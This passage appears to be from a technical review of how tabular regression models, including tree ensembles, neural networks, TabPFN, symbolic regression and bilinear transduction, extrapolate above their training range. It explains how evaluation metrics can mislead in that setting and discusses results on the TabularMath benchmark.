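scikit-learn's *r2_score* and Cheng and colleagues compare the model with the mean of the test targets, but not all researchers do. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), a study that tries to predict hundreds of life outcomes, uses the mean of the training targets. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, argue for the training mean because R² should compare two predictors, and nobody could have predicted with a test mean they did not yet know.

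On a random split, the choice hardly matters. Hawinkel and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the training mean is (n + 1)/n times the variance of the targets, where n is the number of training rows. With 102 rows, that is 1% more than the variance. The result assumes that training and test targets have the same mean, which is not true in an output-based split.

Suppose a model is trained on targets from 0 to 80 and tested on targets from 80 to 100. The training mean is 40, on average 50 below the test targets. A model that always answers 80 has an R² of −3 against the test mean and 0.95 against the training mean. Using the training mean therefore makes a model that can't extrapolate at all look excellent.

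For this kind of test, the largest training target is a more useful baseline, because a model returns that value if its predictions stop rising at the edge of its training data. The model with an RMSE of 5 removes 81% of that baseline's squared error. The tester should also report the RMSE, which doesn't depend on the variance of the queries.

### Counting correct answers

Rounded accuracy is the share of queries for which the prediction and the target round to the same integer:

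A = (100/n) Σ 1{round(ŷᵢ) = round(yᵢ)},

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two integers match and 0 otherwise. For integer targets, an answer counts if it is within half a unit. For other targets, it also matters where the target lies between two integers. If the correct price is $70.875, an answer of $71.40 counts as right and an answer of $70.40 as wrong, although the second is closer.

Rounded accuracy counts an error of 1 the same as an error of 1,000. It also depends on the unit, because a model can get every price right to the nearest dollar but most of them wrong to the nearest cent. Guessing scores well when targets cover only a few integers. If a rule's high answers are all 7 or 8, a model that always answers 8 scores about 50%.

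Very large targets can also be scored wrongly, because many programs store numbers in a 32-bit format that keeps only about seven significant digits. One table in TabularMath has targets of up to 25 billion, and converting them to this format changes the rounded target in 610 of its 2,048 rows. Even the correct rule could then appear to fail, so Cheng and colleagues leave the table out of their main analysis. They also found that their scoring code compared each prediction from one method, xRFM, with every target instead of only the target for its own row. Correcting this mistake raised xRFM's recorded accuracy on random splits of 2,048 rows from 1.7% to 36.8%.

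Tolerance accuracy counts an answer as right if its relative error is small enough. Cheng and colleagues accept a prediction if

|ŷ − y| ≤ τ · max(1, |y|),

with τ set to 0.5%, 1% or 5%. At 1%, any answer within $4.32 of the $432 sale would count. The maximum in the formula prevents trouble near zero. As *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) illustrates, an error of 1 is 200% of a target of 0.5 but only 0.5% of a target of 200. A tolerance of 0.5% is therefore stricter than rounding for integer targets below 100 and more lenient for those above.

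The main weakness of a tolerance is that it gives credit for predictions just inside the training range. If prices run evenly up to $200 and the tester holds out the top 20%, a model that always answers $160 is within 5% of the correct price on about a fifth of the queries. If the tester holds out only the top 1%, a model that always answers $198 is within 5% on all of them. On TabularMath's tables of school arithmetic, the largest training target is within 5% of the answer for 15.2% of high queries, about four times the share it gets right to the nearest integer. A tester should therefore report the score for always answering the largest training target alongside the model's score.

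### Exceeding the range and ranking the queries

Some scores ignore the size of the error. Exploration accuracy, which Xiong and colleagues introduced, is the share of high queries for which the prediction is at least as large as the largest training target. They meant it to give zero to any model that can't predict beyond its training data. But a model that always returns the largest training target scores 100%, because their definition counts equality. Requiring the prediction to be strictly larger would fix this.

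A more serious flaw is that any large number counts as correct, so a model that answers one million to everything also scores 100%. Because the test contains only high queries, it can't show whether a model also predicts high values for ordinary rows.

Scoring only the highest outcomes can favor forecasts that are too high, a known problem in forecasting. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. Another, the "extremist", knew it too but always added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster had a mean absolute error of 0.64, compared with 2.51 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

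A model that has found a deterministic rule cannot score worse than one that systematically predicts too high, but the ranking of imperfect models can still reverse when only outputs above the training range are tested. Suppose a model is exact within the training range and 10 too low above it. Adding 10 to all its predictions would make it perfect on an output-based split but wrong on every query whose answer lies within the training range.

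*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI weather models with a physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally did best when scored only on the records that occurred, but at longer forecast ranges it did considerably worse than the AI models on a score that also penalizes false alarms. The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the heat records it forecast did not happen. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73% of heat records, but only 29% of those it forecast did not happen.

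Exploration accuracy corresponds to the share of record highs that a forecaster predicted. To make it informative, a tester can add queries whose true values fall within the training range and also report the share of predictions above that range that are false alarms.

Extrapolative precision measures how well a model ranks materials. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) hold out the 5% of materials with the highest values and mix them with an equal number of ordinary ones. They then take the 30% of this test set with the highest predictions and count how many belong to the true top 30%. With 100 high and 100 ordinary materials, that means selecting 60. If 40 of those are in the true top 60, 15 are high materials outside it, and 5 are ordinary, the plain precision is 40/60, or 67%.

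In the full dataset, however, ordinary materials outnumber high ones by 19 to 1, so Segal and colleagues give errors on ordinary materials 19 times the weight. Counting each of the 5 ordinary materials as 19 selections gives a precision of 40/(40 + 15 + 95), or 27%. This is closer to the precision a chemist would get when screening a whole database.

Because only the order matters, a model that predicts half of every true value gets a perfect score. The capped rule also does fairly well, with an average precision of 60%. It gives all 100 high materials the same prediction, so choosing 60 of them at random yields 36 of the true top 60 on average.

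The table below shows several of these scores for five artificial models. The largest training target is 80, and the queries are the integers from 81 to 100.

| Model's answer | R² | Rounded accuracy | Within 5% | Exploration accuracy | Order of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y + 1 | 0.97 | 0% | 100% | 100% | correct |
| always 80 | −3.3 | 0% | 20% | 100% | all tied |
| y/2 | −61 | 0% | 0% | 0% | correct |
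| always 1,000 | −24,878 | 0% | 0% | 100% | all tied |
| y, except 1,000 for the last query | −1,217 | 95% | 95% | 100% | correct |

### When a close answer is good enough

One objection to rounded accuracy is that most people who use regression models don't need exact answers. An engineer who adds a safety margin to every load can accept an error of a few percent. For a chemist choosing which 60 compounds to make, ranking the best ones near the top matters more than the predicted values. Rounding can also hide progress. A cubic polynomial that Cheng and colleagues fitted to their tables got 33.2% of high queries right to the nearest integer but 53.6% within 1%.

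The objection is right about those uses, and the score should depend on what the prediction is for. The engineer needs a tolerance no wider than the safety margin, and the chemist needs extrapolative precision. Someone who issues warnings needs to count both misses and false alarms, weighted by the harm each does. Biegert and colleagues used a score that includes false alarms, but it can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so they caution against using it where missing a hazard is the worse mistake.

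For invoices, payroll and tax, a prediction that is close but not exact is wrong. The shop should score to the cent, because rounding to the nearest dollar would count a prediction of $431.60 for the $432 item as correct.

Exact answers are useful evidence even when small errors are acceptable. A model that is within 1% just above the training range may be following a curve that drifts away from the rule at higher values. If it instead gets 26 different three-digit answers exactly right, it has very probably found the rule, or one that agrees with it over that range.

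## What different models predict above the training range

A rule with one input is enough to show how differently models behave beyond their training data. Suppose the rule is y = x² and the training table has eight rows, with x running from 1 to 8 and targets from 1 to 64. The first query is x = 10, where the correct answer is 100. The second is farther out, at x = 100, where the correct answer is 10,000.

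| Model | Prediction at x = 10 | Prediction at x = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five nearest rows | 38 | 38 |
| Random forest | about 57 | about 57 |
| Nearest row | 64 | 64 |
| Regression tree | at most 64 | at most 64 |
| Boosted trees | about 64 | about 64 |
| Least-squares line | 75 | 885 |
| Continuation of the last segment | 94 | 1,444 |
| Quadratic or log-linear fit | 100 | 10,000 |

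The nearest row, a fully grown tree, straight segments between the points, the quadratic and the log-linear fit all reproduce the eight training targets exactly. But their predictions at x = 10 range from 64 to 100, and the difference can only come from their inductive biases.

### Models that average training targets

A nearest-neighbor model finds the training rows most similar to the query and averages their targets. With one neighbor, it predicts 64 for x = 10, which is the target of x = 8. With five neighbors, it predicts 38, the average of 16, 25, 36, 49 and 64.

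A regression tree uses yes-or-no tests on the inputs, such as whether x is above 7.5, to divide the training rows into groups called leaves. It predicts the average target in the query's leaf. If x = 8 is the only training row in its leaf, the query x = 10 falls in that leaf too, and the tree predicts 64. If the leaf also contains x = 7, the prediction is 56.5.

A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows. A resample of eight rows drawn with replacement omits x = 8 about 34% of the time, and a tree grown without that row can't predict more than 49. The average over many fully grown trees is about 57, so the forest does worse here than a single tree.

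All three models predict a weighted average of training targets,

ŷ = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Such an average can't exceed the largest target in it, so no choice of settings and no amount of data from below the cut-off can push the prediction above the training range.

*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) trains a tree-based model on a very simple rule, y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, plus a little noise. Every training input is between 0 and 1, so the targets are at most slightly above 6. In the hardest test, every input is between 1.3 and 2, and the true values run from 7.8 to 12. The tree's predictions stay within the range of the training targets, so they are all too low. A variant that adds Gaussian processes, a method for fitting smooth curves, has much lower errors.

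Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add trees together instead of averaging them. The model starts from a constant, here the mean target of 25.5. Each new tree fits the remaining errors, and the model adds a fraction of that tree's output. At x = 8 the initial error is 38.5. If each tree isolates that row and the fraction is 0.1, the error shrinks by 10% a round and is about 0.2 after 50 rounds. No tree has a split that separates x = 10 from x = 8, because no training point lies above 8. The model therefore predicts about 64 at both points.

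Cheng and colleagues' random forest can't predict above the largest training target, but their three boosted ensembles can, so the claim that none of their tree ensembles can is not strictly true. Suppose a shop charges $10 for gift wrapping and $10 for express delivery, and the training data include orders with neither service, with wrapping only and with delivery only. Boosted trees that each split once will learn to add $10 for each service. For an order with both, they predict $20, which is correct and twice the largest training target.

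Boosted trees can't respond to changes in an input beyond its training range, so they treat any larger value as the largest one in the training data. In the ten invoices above, the highest base price was $220. An ensemble that priced every item up to $220 perfectly would still treat the $500 item as a $220 one. With a 20% discount and 8% tax, it would predict a total of $190 instead of $432.

### Lines and curves with a fixed form

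The least-squares line through the eight points is ŷ = 9x − 15. It has an R² of 0.95 on the training rows, but its prediction at x = 10 is 25 too low. Joining the points with straight segments fits them exactly, and the last segment rises by 15 per unit of x. Extending that segment to x = 10 gives 64 + 30 = 94.

A quadratic, ŷ = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x², predicts 100 because the true rule is itself a quadratic. When the true rule is not a quadratic, the model can fit well in the training range and still be wrong above it. For example, the best-fitting quadratic for y = x³ on the same eight inputs predicts 884.5 at x = 10, where the correct value is 1,000.

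A log-linear model fits a straight line to the logarithms, log ŷ = a + b log x. For y = x², the fit gives a = 0 and b = 2. With several inputs, the model can represent any product of powers, such as price times quantity, but not a product plus a constant. If y = x² + 10, the best log-linear fit predicts about 73 at x = 10. The correct value is 110, and the prediction is below even the largest training value, 74.

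### Neural networks far from their data

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one layer of such units computes

f(x) = c + Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

As the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, it can be written as x = tv with t growing. The quantity inside unit j is t(wⱼ·v) + bⱼ, which changes sign at most once. After the last unit has switched on or off, each unit contributes either a constant or a straight line, so the network's output is a straight line in t, with slope Σ aⱼ(wⱼ·v) over the units that are on.

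This argument allows a network to follow a curve far past the training data before it straightens out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that training makes this unlikely. They prove that, in the idealized case of infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitely small steps, the slope approaches its final value with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/t. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The R² of these lines was always above 0.99.

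A ReLU network trained on the eight squares would therefore probably continue at about the slope it had near x = 8. If it joined the points with straight segments, it would predict 94 at x = 10, only 6% below the correct value of 100, so a test just above the training range could make the network look as if it had nearly learned the rule. At x = 100, the same line gives 1,444 instead of 10,000.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots but did well on linear rules. With suitable settings, they also learned the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along any ray from the origin. To extrapolate linear rules, the networks need training data in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive or one input never varied. Ordinary least squares does not need data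 in every direction. Some inputs, such as prices, are always positive, but people usually subtract the mean from each input before training a network. This puts data on both sides of the origin and may be enough to meet the condition.

How a network extrapolates depends on the function its units apply. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolates quadratic rules well, but a four-layer version does not, because repeated squaring produces polynomials of much higher degree. Someone therefore has to know the right curve and build it into the network.

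*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports what looks like the opposite behavior. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions drifted toward a constant close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For squared error, that best prediction is the mean training target, which is 25.5 in the x² example. The drift appeared in eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as added noise, rotation, and sketches in place of photographs. Exceptions included images altered on purpose to cause errors.

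One explanation for why neural networks give nearly constant predictions on unfamiliar inputs is that training tunes each layer to respond to a few patterns in the features it receives. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns poorly, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the bias terms, the constants added in each layer, which together come close to the best constant prediction. Measurements on networks trained on digits and small photographs supported both parts of this explanation.

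Both results can hold if a network's output grows in a straight line as the input gets larger, but less steeply in unfamiliar directions. Xu and colleagues keep the input's direction fixed and increase its size. The theorem of Kang and colleagues covers inputs of limited size, and the signal weakens because their direction is unfamiliar. It also concerns ReLU networks without bias terms, apart from a constant added at the end in one result. Without that constant, f(tx) = t·f(x) for any positive t, because max(0, tz) = t max(0, z) in every layer. Doubling the input therefore doubles the output, which is the straight-line growth that Xu and colleagues describe.

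The results of Kang and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues would conflict if "drifts toward a constant" were meant to cover inputs that keep growing in a familiar direction. Some networks do level off on such inputs. Transformers, for example, contain layers that rescale their features to a standard size, which removes the growth. But Kang and colleagues assume many input variables and little change in the distribution of the targets, and an output-based split deliberately changes that distribution. For a table with a few numeric columns and values larger than those in training, the result of Xu and colleagues seems the better guide.

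### How synthetic pretraining shapes a prediction

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on a very large number of synthetic tables. It takes a new table's training rows and the query together as input and predicts the query's target without further training. TabPFN is the best-known example.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain how version 2 of it works. Its developers generated about 130 million tables from random networks of cause and effect, in which each variable is a function of some others plus noise. The functions are themselves small neural networks or decision trees. The developers divided each table into training and test rows and trained the transformer to give the true test targets a high probability. In effect, it learned to approximate

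p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ.

Here D is the table, π is a possible process behind it, and p(π | D) is how plausible that process is given the rows. The prediction is an average over every process that could have produced the table, weighted by plausibility. Before any rows are seen, a process's plausibility depends only on how often the generator produces that kind of process. *Position*, a 2025 paper on networks trained this way, points out that practitioners can therefore choose the model's inductive bias by choosing the synthetic data.

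Suppose that, given the eight squares, the model assigns equal probability to two continuations, one that rises to 100 at x = 10 and one that stays at 64. Averaging them gives a prediction of 82, which matches neither. A model that averages this way can follow a trend above the training range and still almost never return an exact answer.

The pretraining also includes few test targets above the training range, because the test rows in each synthetic table come from the same distribution as the training rows, as in a random split.

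Zhang and colleagues gave version 2 of TabPFN a training set of 31 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and tested its predictions out to ±4.5. The rules were a straight line, the parabola x², a step and a zigzag. Beyond the data, TabPFN's predictions stayed at roughly the last observed level. For the parabola, it predicted about 1 at x = 4.5, where the true value is 20.25. A Gaussian process's predictions fell quickly to zero, its default value without data. The gains that Gaussian processes brought to the tree model may therefore not last far from the data.

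TabPFN's prediction intervals reflected some of the uncertainty beyond the training range. Its 95% intervals there contained between 43% and 68% of the parabola's values, depending on the number of training points, while the Gaussian process's contained less than 9%.

More rows don't necessarily help TabPFN when a dataset differs from the synthetic tables it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that it did much worse than ordinary least squares when 100 inputs all had a coefficient of 1, and larger samples didn't help. They suspect that the program that generated the synthetic tables rarely produces rules in which so many inputs matter equally, but outsiders can't check because the tables are not public.

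The form of a model's output also affects how high it can predict. According to *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026), TabPFN versions 2 and 3 spread their probability over 5,000 intervals, with tails that extend beyond the outermost two. TabICLv2 predicts 999 quantiles and also adds tails. The tails let these models put some probability above any value, however large, which a forest cannot do. TabDPT rescales the targets by their mean and standard deviation, then uses 2,048 equal intervals over a fixed span. In the x² example, 100 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the training mean, so TabDPT can predict it only if the span extends that far.

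Newer models still have this problem. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) tests several of them on noiseless data from a damped oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring until it comes to rest. They reproduce the oscillation within the range of the data but lose it immediately outside. Their average predictions settle near the resting position instead of holding the last value as version 2 did on the parabola. This may not mean they have learned how springs behave, because the resting position is also close to the average of the oscillation.

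Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the version released in September 2026, which adds each input value's rank among the training values in the same column as an input. Every value above the training maximum, such as x = 10 or x = 100, has the same rank. The model also receives the standardized value, so it can still distinguish the two. Some of its synthetic tables now have test rows from a different group than the training rows.

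This version does well on benchmarks that hold out either whole groups, such as a new hospital, or later time periods. On those benchmarks, it matches the best competing methods for tables of up to 100,000 rows. But neither kind of split sorts the rows by target, so good results on them may not carry over to queries above the training range.

### Searching for the formula itself

PySR, a symbolic regression program by Miles Cranmer, searches for a formula by imitating evolution. It starts with random short formulas, changes their operators or constants, swaps parts between them, and keeps those that fit the data well for their length. It returns the best formula it found at each length, so the user can weigh accuracy against simplicity.

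On the eight squares, the squared errors of 9x − 15 add up to 168. The formula x·x is shorter, contains no constants and has no error. The search will almost certainly find this formula, which gives 100 at x = 10.

Fit alone doesn't settle the matter, however. Cheng and colleagues let PySR use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, rounding down and absolute values. With these it can also write

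(x² + 64 − |x² − 64|)/2,

which is the capped rule from earlier with a cap of 64, and it fits all eight rows perfectly. PySR prefers x·x only because it is shorter. The method assumes that the true rule is a short formula in the operators supplied, and that the search finds it in the time allowed, which Cheng and colleagues set at 120 seconds per table.

Compound interest breaks this assumption. A loan of p at a yearly rate r grows to p(1 + r)ⁿ after n years, and the six operators can't express a power whose exponent changes from row to row. The user could add a power operator, but each added operator increases the number of candidate formulas to search.

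Arithmetic units build the operations into a neural network instead. The neural arithmetic logic unit, introduced in 2018, has one part that adds and subtracts inputs and one that multiplies and divides them. The second part relies on logarithms turning products into sums:

m = exp(w₁ log|x₁| + … + wₖ log|xₖ|).

A weight of 1 multiplies the output by an input, −1 divides the output by it, and 0 leaves it out. The design confines the weights to between −1 and 1 and pulls them toward these three values. To square x, a first layer can copy it and a second layer can multiply the copies.

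The weights have to be almost exactly right. If both end up at 0.98 instead of 1, the unit computes x^1.96, which gives 91 at x = 10 instead of 100. The method assumes that the rule consists of a few additions and multiplications and that training finds the exact weights. The 2018 unit also fails on products with a negative input. It takes absolute values, which discards the sign, so it computes −3 times 4 as 12.

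A multiplication unit from 2020 avoids this by multiplying terms of the form wᵢxᵢ + 1 − wᵢ, with weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes the input and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1, so the included inputs keep their signs. Neither unit handles a coupon that takes $5 off orders above $50, because that requires a comparison. Cheng and colleagues suggest arithmetic modules as one way to improve tabular models, but they didn't test any.

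### Predicting from a known row and a difference

Yuxuan Wang and Ross King proposed a pairwise formulation for finding drugs that are more active than any known one. The model takes two rows and predicts the difference between their targets. Adding that difference to the target of a known row, the anchor, gives a prediction for the new row. Eight rows provide 56 ordered pairs, with target differences ranging from −63 to 63.

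Even a tree can predict values outside the training range this way. If each pair is described by its anchor and the change in x, the query x = 10 with anchor 8 has a change of 2. The most similar training pair goes from 6 to 8, and its output rises by 28, so a tree that puts the two pairs in the same leaf predicts 64 + 28 = 92. A forest still averages training differences, the largest of which is 63, so its prediction can never exceed 64 + 63 = 127, however large x becomes.

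The assumption is that a given change has about the same effect above the training range as it had on similar pairs inside it. This fails even for y = x², where increasing x from 6 to 8 adds 28 to y but increasing it from 8 to 10 adds 36.

Bilinear transduction, which Segal and colleagues adapted for materials and molecules, also starts from an anchor and a difference, but combines them in a more specific way. It predicts

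ŷ = f(Δ)·g(a),

where a is the anchor's inputs, Δ is the query's inputs minus the anchor's, and f and g are networks that each produce a list of numbers. The prediction is the sum of the products of matching entries. In training, the anchor is always the row with the lower target, so the model practices predicting upward.

For the square rule, three products are enough:

(a + Δ)² = 1·a² + 2Δ·a + Δ²·1.

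With anchor 5 and difference 5, this gives 25 + 50 + 25 = 100. No training pair combines these two values, because their sum, 10, is above the training limit of x = 8. But the training pairs include anchor 5 with differences 1, 2 and 3, and difference 5 with anchors 1, 2 and 3. Together with the nine pairs whose anchors and differences are both 1, 2 or 3, these pairs determine the missing value if three products are enough. The model can then answer a query above the training range by recombining parts it has seen.

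Segal and colleagues choose as the anchor the training row whose difference from the query is most like a difference between two training rows. For one compound of boron, rhenium and uranium, the anchor contained holmium. The matching training pair had thorium in place of uranium and dysprosium in place of holmium. Thorium is two places from uranium in the periodic table, and dysprosium is next to holmium, so the model in effect completed an analogy.

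In the x² table, the anchors 3 to 8 all tie because their differences from 10 all occur in training. Of these, x = 8 is a poor choice because it has no row above it and so never served as an anchor. Ties like this should be rare in data with many inputs, but they show that a familiar difference alone doesn't make an anchor a good choice.

Bilinear transduction assumes that a few products of this kind describe the rule both inside and above the training range. The income tax with a second bracket violates this assumption. In a training table of bills up to 5,000, an extra 10,000 of income always adds 1,000 of tax, whichever taxpayer serves as the anchor. Above an income of 50,000, it adds 3,000, but no pair of training rows crosses that threshold.

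## Experiments on tables generated by known rules

The x² table shows how each kind of model behaves, but one short rule with a single input can't show how often models fail on the rules people use. Measuring that frequency requires many rules, each with a program that computes the right answers.

Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, generated two million training questions for each of many types of school mathematics problem. They tested interpolation and extrapolation separately, using extrapolation questions that had, for example, larger numbers or more numbers than the training questions. A transformer answered 76% of the interpolation questions exactly and 50% of the extrapolation questions. The two tests don't cover the same types of question, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much extrapolation lowers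 accuracy. The networks could add larger numbers than any in training, but they failed completely at adding more numbers. When the questions were sums of ones, the transformer was right for up to six ones but gave 6 as the sum of seven ones.

These networks read each question as text, including the plus and minus signs, so the input specified which operations to apply. A model trained on a table also has to infer the operations.

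### From a word problem to a table

Cheng and colleagues built TabularMath from 100 problems in GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems, and 14 from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. They explain the method with a problem about a garden that has 10 yellow flowers, 80% more purple flowers than yellow, and 25% as many green flowers as yellow and purple combined. The total is 10 + 18 + 7 = 35 flowers.

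The language model GPT-5 turned each problem into two programs, one that draws new values for the numbers in the problem and one that calculates the answer. For the garden, the first program rejects any draw that would give fractions of a flower. A draw of 20 yellow flowers, 50% and 40% gives a total of 70, while 40 yellow flowers, 50% and 12% gives 112, so the total can be higher even when one input is lower.

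Cheng and colleagues kept a pair of programs only if it reproduced the published answer from the original numbers, and they discarded a problem after 20 failed attempts. A program with faulty logic could pass this check by luck. The table it generates would still be a fair test, because the program defines the rule even if the problem's writer had a different one in mind.

Each table has 2,048 rows. The main results use 128 rows drawn from each table, with 26 held out as queries. The queries were chosen once at random and once by taking the rows with the highest targets. In the school arithmetic tables, nearly all the queries chosen by highest target had a target above every training target, but most had all their original inputs within the training ranges.

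The tables also contain columns calculated from the original inputs, such as logarithms, remainders, and whether a number is odd or even. This brings the average school arithmetic table to 45 columns. None of the added columns reveals the answer, and the closest one matches the rounded target in 29% of its table's rows.

### Results with 128 rows

Cheng and colleagues tested nine tabular methods with fixed settings: two versions of TabPFN, four tree ensembles, and three recent methods that train a new model on each table (TabM, RealMLP and xRFM). They compared these methods with several ways of fitting formulas and with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The language model received the rows as text and had to reply with a list of numbers.

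The table below gives results for the school arithmetic tables. Accuracy means rounded accuracy, and an arithmetic table counts as solved if the method got every high query right.

| Method | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, high queries | Median R², high queries | Tables solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 | 2 |
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 | 0 |
| TabM | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 | 0 |
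| Four tree ensembles | 4.6–5.2% | 0.0–0.2% | −5.2 to −3.4 | 0 |
| Linear regression | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 | 14 |
| Quadratic regression | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 | 34 |
| Quadratic in the inputs and their reciprocals | 49.3% | 46.4% | 0.98 | 41 |
| PySR | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 | 72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (87 tables) | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 | 32 |
| Always the largest training target | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 | 1 |

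TabPFN v2.5 is the only one of the nine tabular methods with a positive median R² on the high queries, so its predictions rise above the training range. But it predicted no high query correctly in 70 of the 100 tables. It had an R² above 0.8 in 42 tables, and in 33 of those it predicted fewer than 20% of the queries correctly.

Most of these misses are probably too large to be caused by rounding. TabPFN's median RMSE was 0.022 standard deviations of the training targets on the random split and 0.57 on the high queries. If the targets have a standard deviation of 50, these are errors of about 1 and 29.

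Ordinary linear regression gave exact answers above the training range more often than any of the nine tabular methods, and quadratic regression did so almost five times as often as TabPFN. The tree ensembles scored close to zero, as expected, because their predictions stay constant beyond the training data.

GPT-OSS-120B got every high query right in 32 tables, none right in 49, and some right in only six. Its answers in those 49 tables were often far off, with a median R² of −11.1. It has no score for 13 wide tables because their prompts were too long for it. Counting them as failures lowers its accuracy from 39.2% to 34.1%, still far above TabPFN's. However, in one table TabPFN answered every high query correctly while GPT-OSS-120B had an R² of −160.

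### Sixteen times more rows

Cheng and colleagues repeated the tests with up to 2,048 rows per table:

| Rows | TabPFN v2.5 accuracy, random split | TabPFN v2.5 accuracy, high queries | TabPFN v2.5 median R², high queries | TabM median R², high queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 | −1.18 |
| 512 | 53.6% | 10.5% | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 58.4% | 9.9% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 2,048 | 62.0% | 8.2% | 0.28 | 0.46 |

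Increasing the training set from 128 to 2,048 rows raised TabPFN's accuracy by 22.5 points on the random split but by 0.4 points on the high queries (95% interval −3.4 to 3.9). The added rows all came from the lower 80% of the outputs, so they made the data denser without extending the range much.

The fall in TabPFN's R² is harder to explain. A change in the spread of the targets can lower R², but TabPFN's median RMSE on the high queries also rose, from 0.44 standard deviations with 512 rows to 0.66 with 2,048. The queries might have become harder for every model, since larger samples tend to contain more extreme targets, but that can't be the whole explanation because TabM improved on the same tables. With 2,048 rows, TabM had a higher R² than TabPFN but got only 3.8% of the high queries right, less than half of TabPFN's share.

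### Results by type of rule

Cheng and colleagues also sorted the 100 school arithmetic tables by the simplest kind of formula that reproduced at least 99% of held-out rows. For this they used all 2,048 rows, including those with high outputs. A rational formula here means a quadratic in the inputs and their reciprocals. The table shows accuracy on high queries, with 128 rows:

| Type of rule | Tables | TabPFN v2.5 | PySR | GPT-OSS-120B |
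|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 14 | 33.5% | 100% | 36.0% |
| Multiplicative | 11 | 0.3% | 100% | 81.8% |
| Quadratic | 19 | 6.5% | 82.0% | 52.5% |
| Rational | 7 | 17.6% | 100% | 14.3% |
| Other | 49 | 1.2% | 58.2% | 26.7% |

For each of the first four types, fitting the type's defining formula to the 102 training rows gives correct answers to all or nearly all of the high queries. This is partly because the tables were grouped by the formulas that fit them. TabPFN's scores are more informative. A linear rule with four inputs has only five unknown numbers, yet TabPFN got two thirds of the high queries in the linear tables wrong when given 102 exact training rows.

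PySR doesn't always find a formula, even when it's one it could write. It scored 82.0% on the quadratic tables, where quadratic regression scored 100%.

The "other" group includes rules with conditions, loops, whole-number operations and roots. Most of the AIME problems are also of this type, and no method did well on them. The scores below leave out one AIME table whose targets are too large to score reliably. With 128 rows, TabPFN v2.5 got 6.8% of random queries right and none of the high ones. The best scores on high queries were 18.3% for the quadratic in the inputs and their reciprocals, and 18.2% for GPT-OSS-120B on 11 of the tables. PySR got 15.7%.

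Always answering with the largest training target scores 10.4% on these tables because some correct answers tie with it, so the best methods beat this constant guess by only about 8 points. With 13 tables, solving one more adds 7.7 points, so small differences between methods mean little. TabPFN's failure on the AIME tables is not specific to extrapolation, since it also answered few of the random queries correctly.

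### Inductive bias or missing information?

Cheng and colleagues attribute TabPFN's failures to inductive bias rather than missing information, and the 72 tables that PySR solved support this, as discussed earlier. Other formula-fitting methods solved five more, bringing the total to 77. The remaining 23 tables are all of the "other" type, and the cause of the failures on them is still unknown, as it is for most of the AIME tables.

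The comparison may favor PySR, because school word problems mostly need just the six operators that Cheng and colleagues gave it. Such a match is what a suitable inductive bias means, and the result doesn't depend on PySR's particular list. Quadratic regression, which has no rounding or absolute values, still solved 34 tables. The comparison shows that some methods have the right bias for these rules, but not that they would be better on ordinary noisy data.

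A more serious problem is that the methods did not receive the same columns. The formula-fitting methods used only the original numeric inputs, while the tabular models also received the derived columns. A quadratic in four inputs has 15 coefficients, which 102 rows can easily determine, but a quadratic in all 45 columns has 1,081, far more than the number of rows. Removing the derived columns therefore gave the formula-fitting methods an easier problem. Running TabPFN on the original inputs alone would test whether this mattered, but Cheng and colleagues report no such run.

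Two of their results suggest that the extra columns are not the main cause. GPT-OSS-120B was also given the derived columns and still answered 39.2% of high queries correctly, although it may have recognized some of the problems. With 2,048 rows, TabPFN reached 62.0% accuracy on the random split despite the extra columns, but its accuracy on high queries hardly changed.

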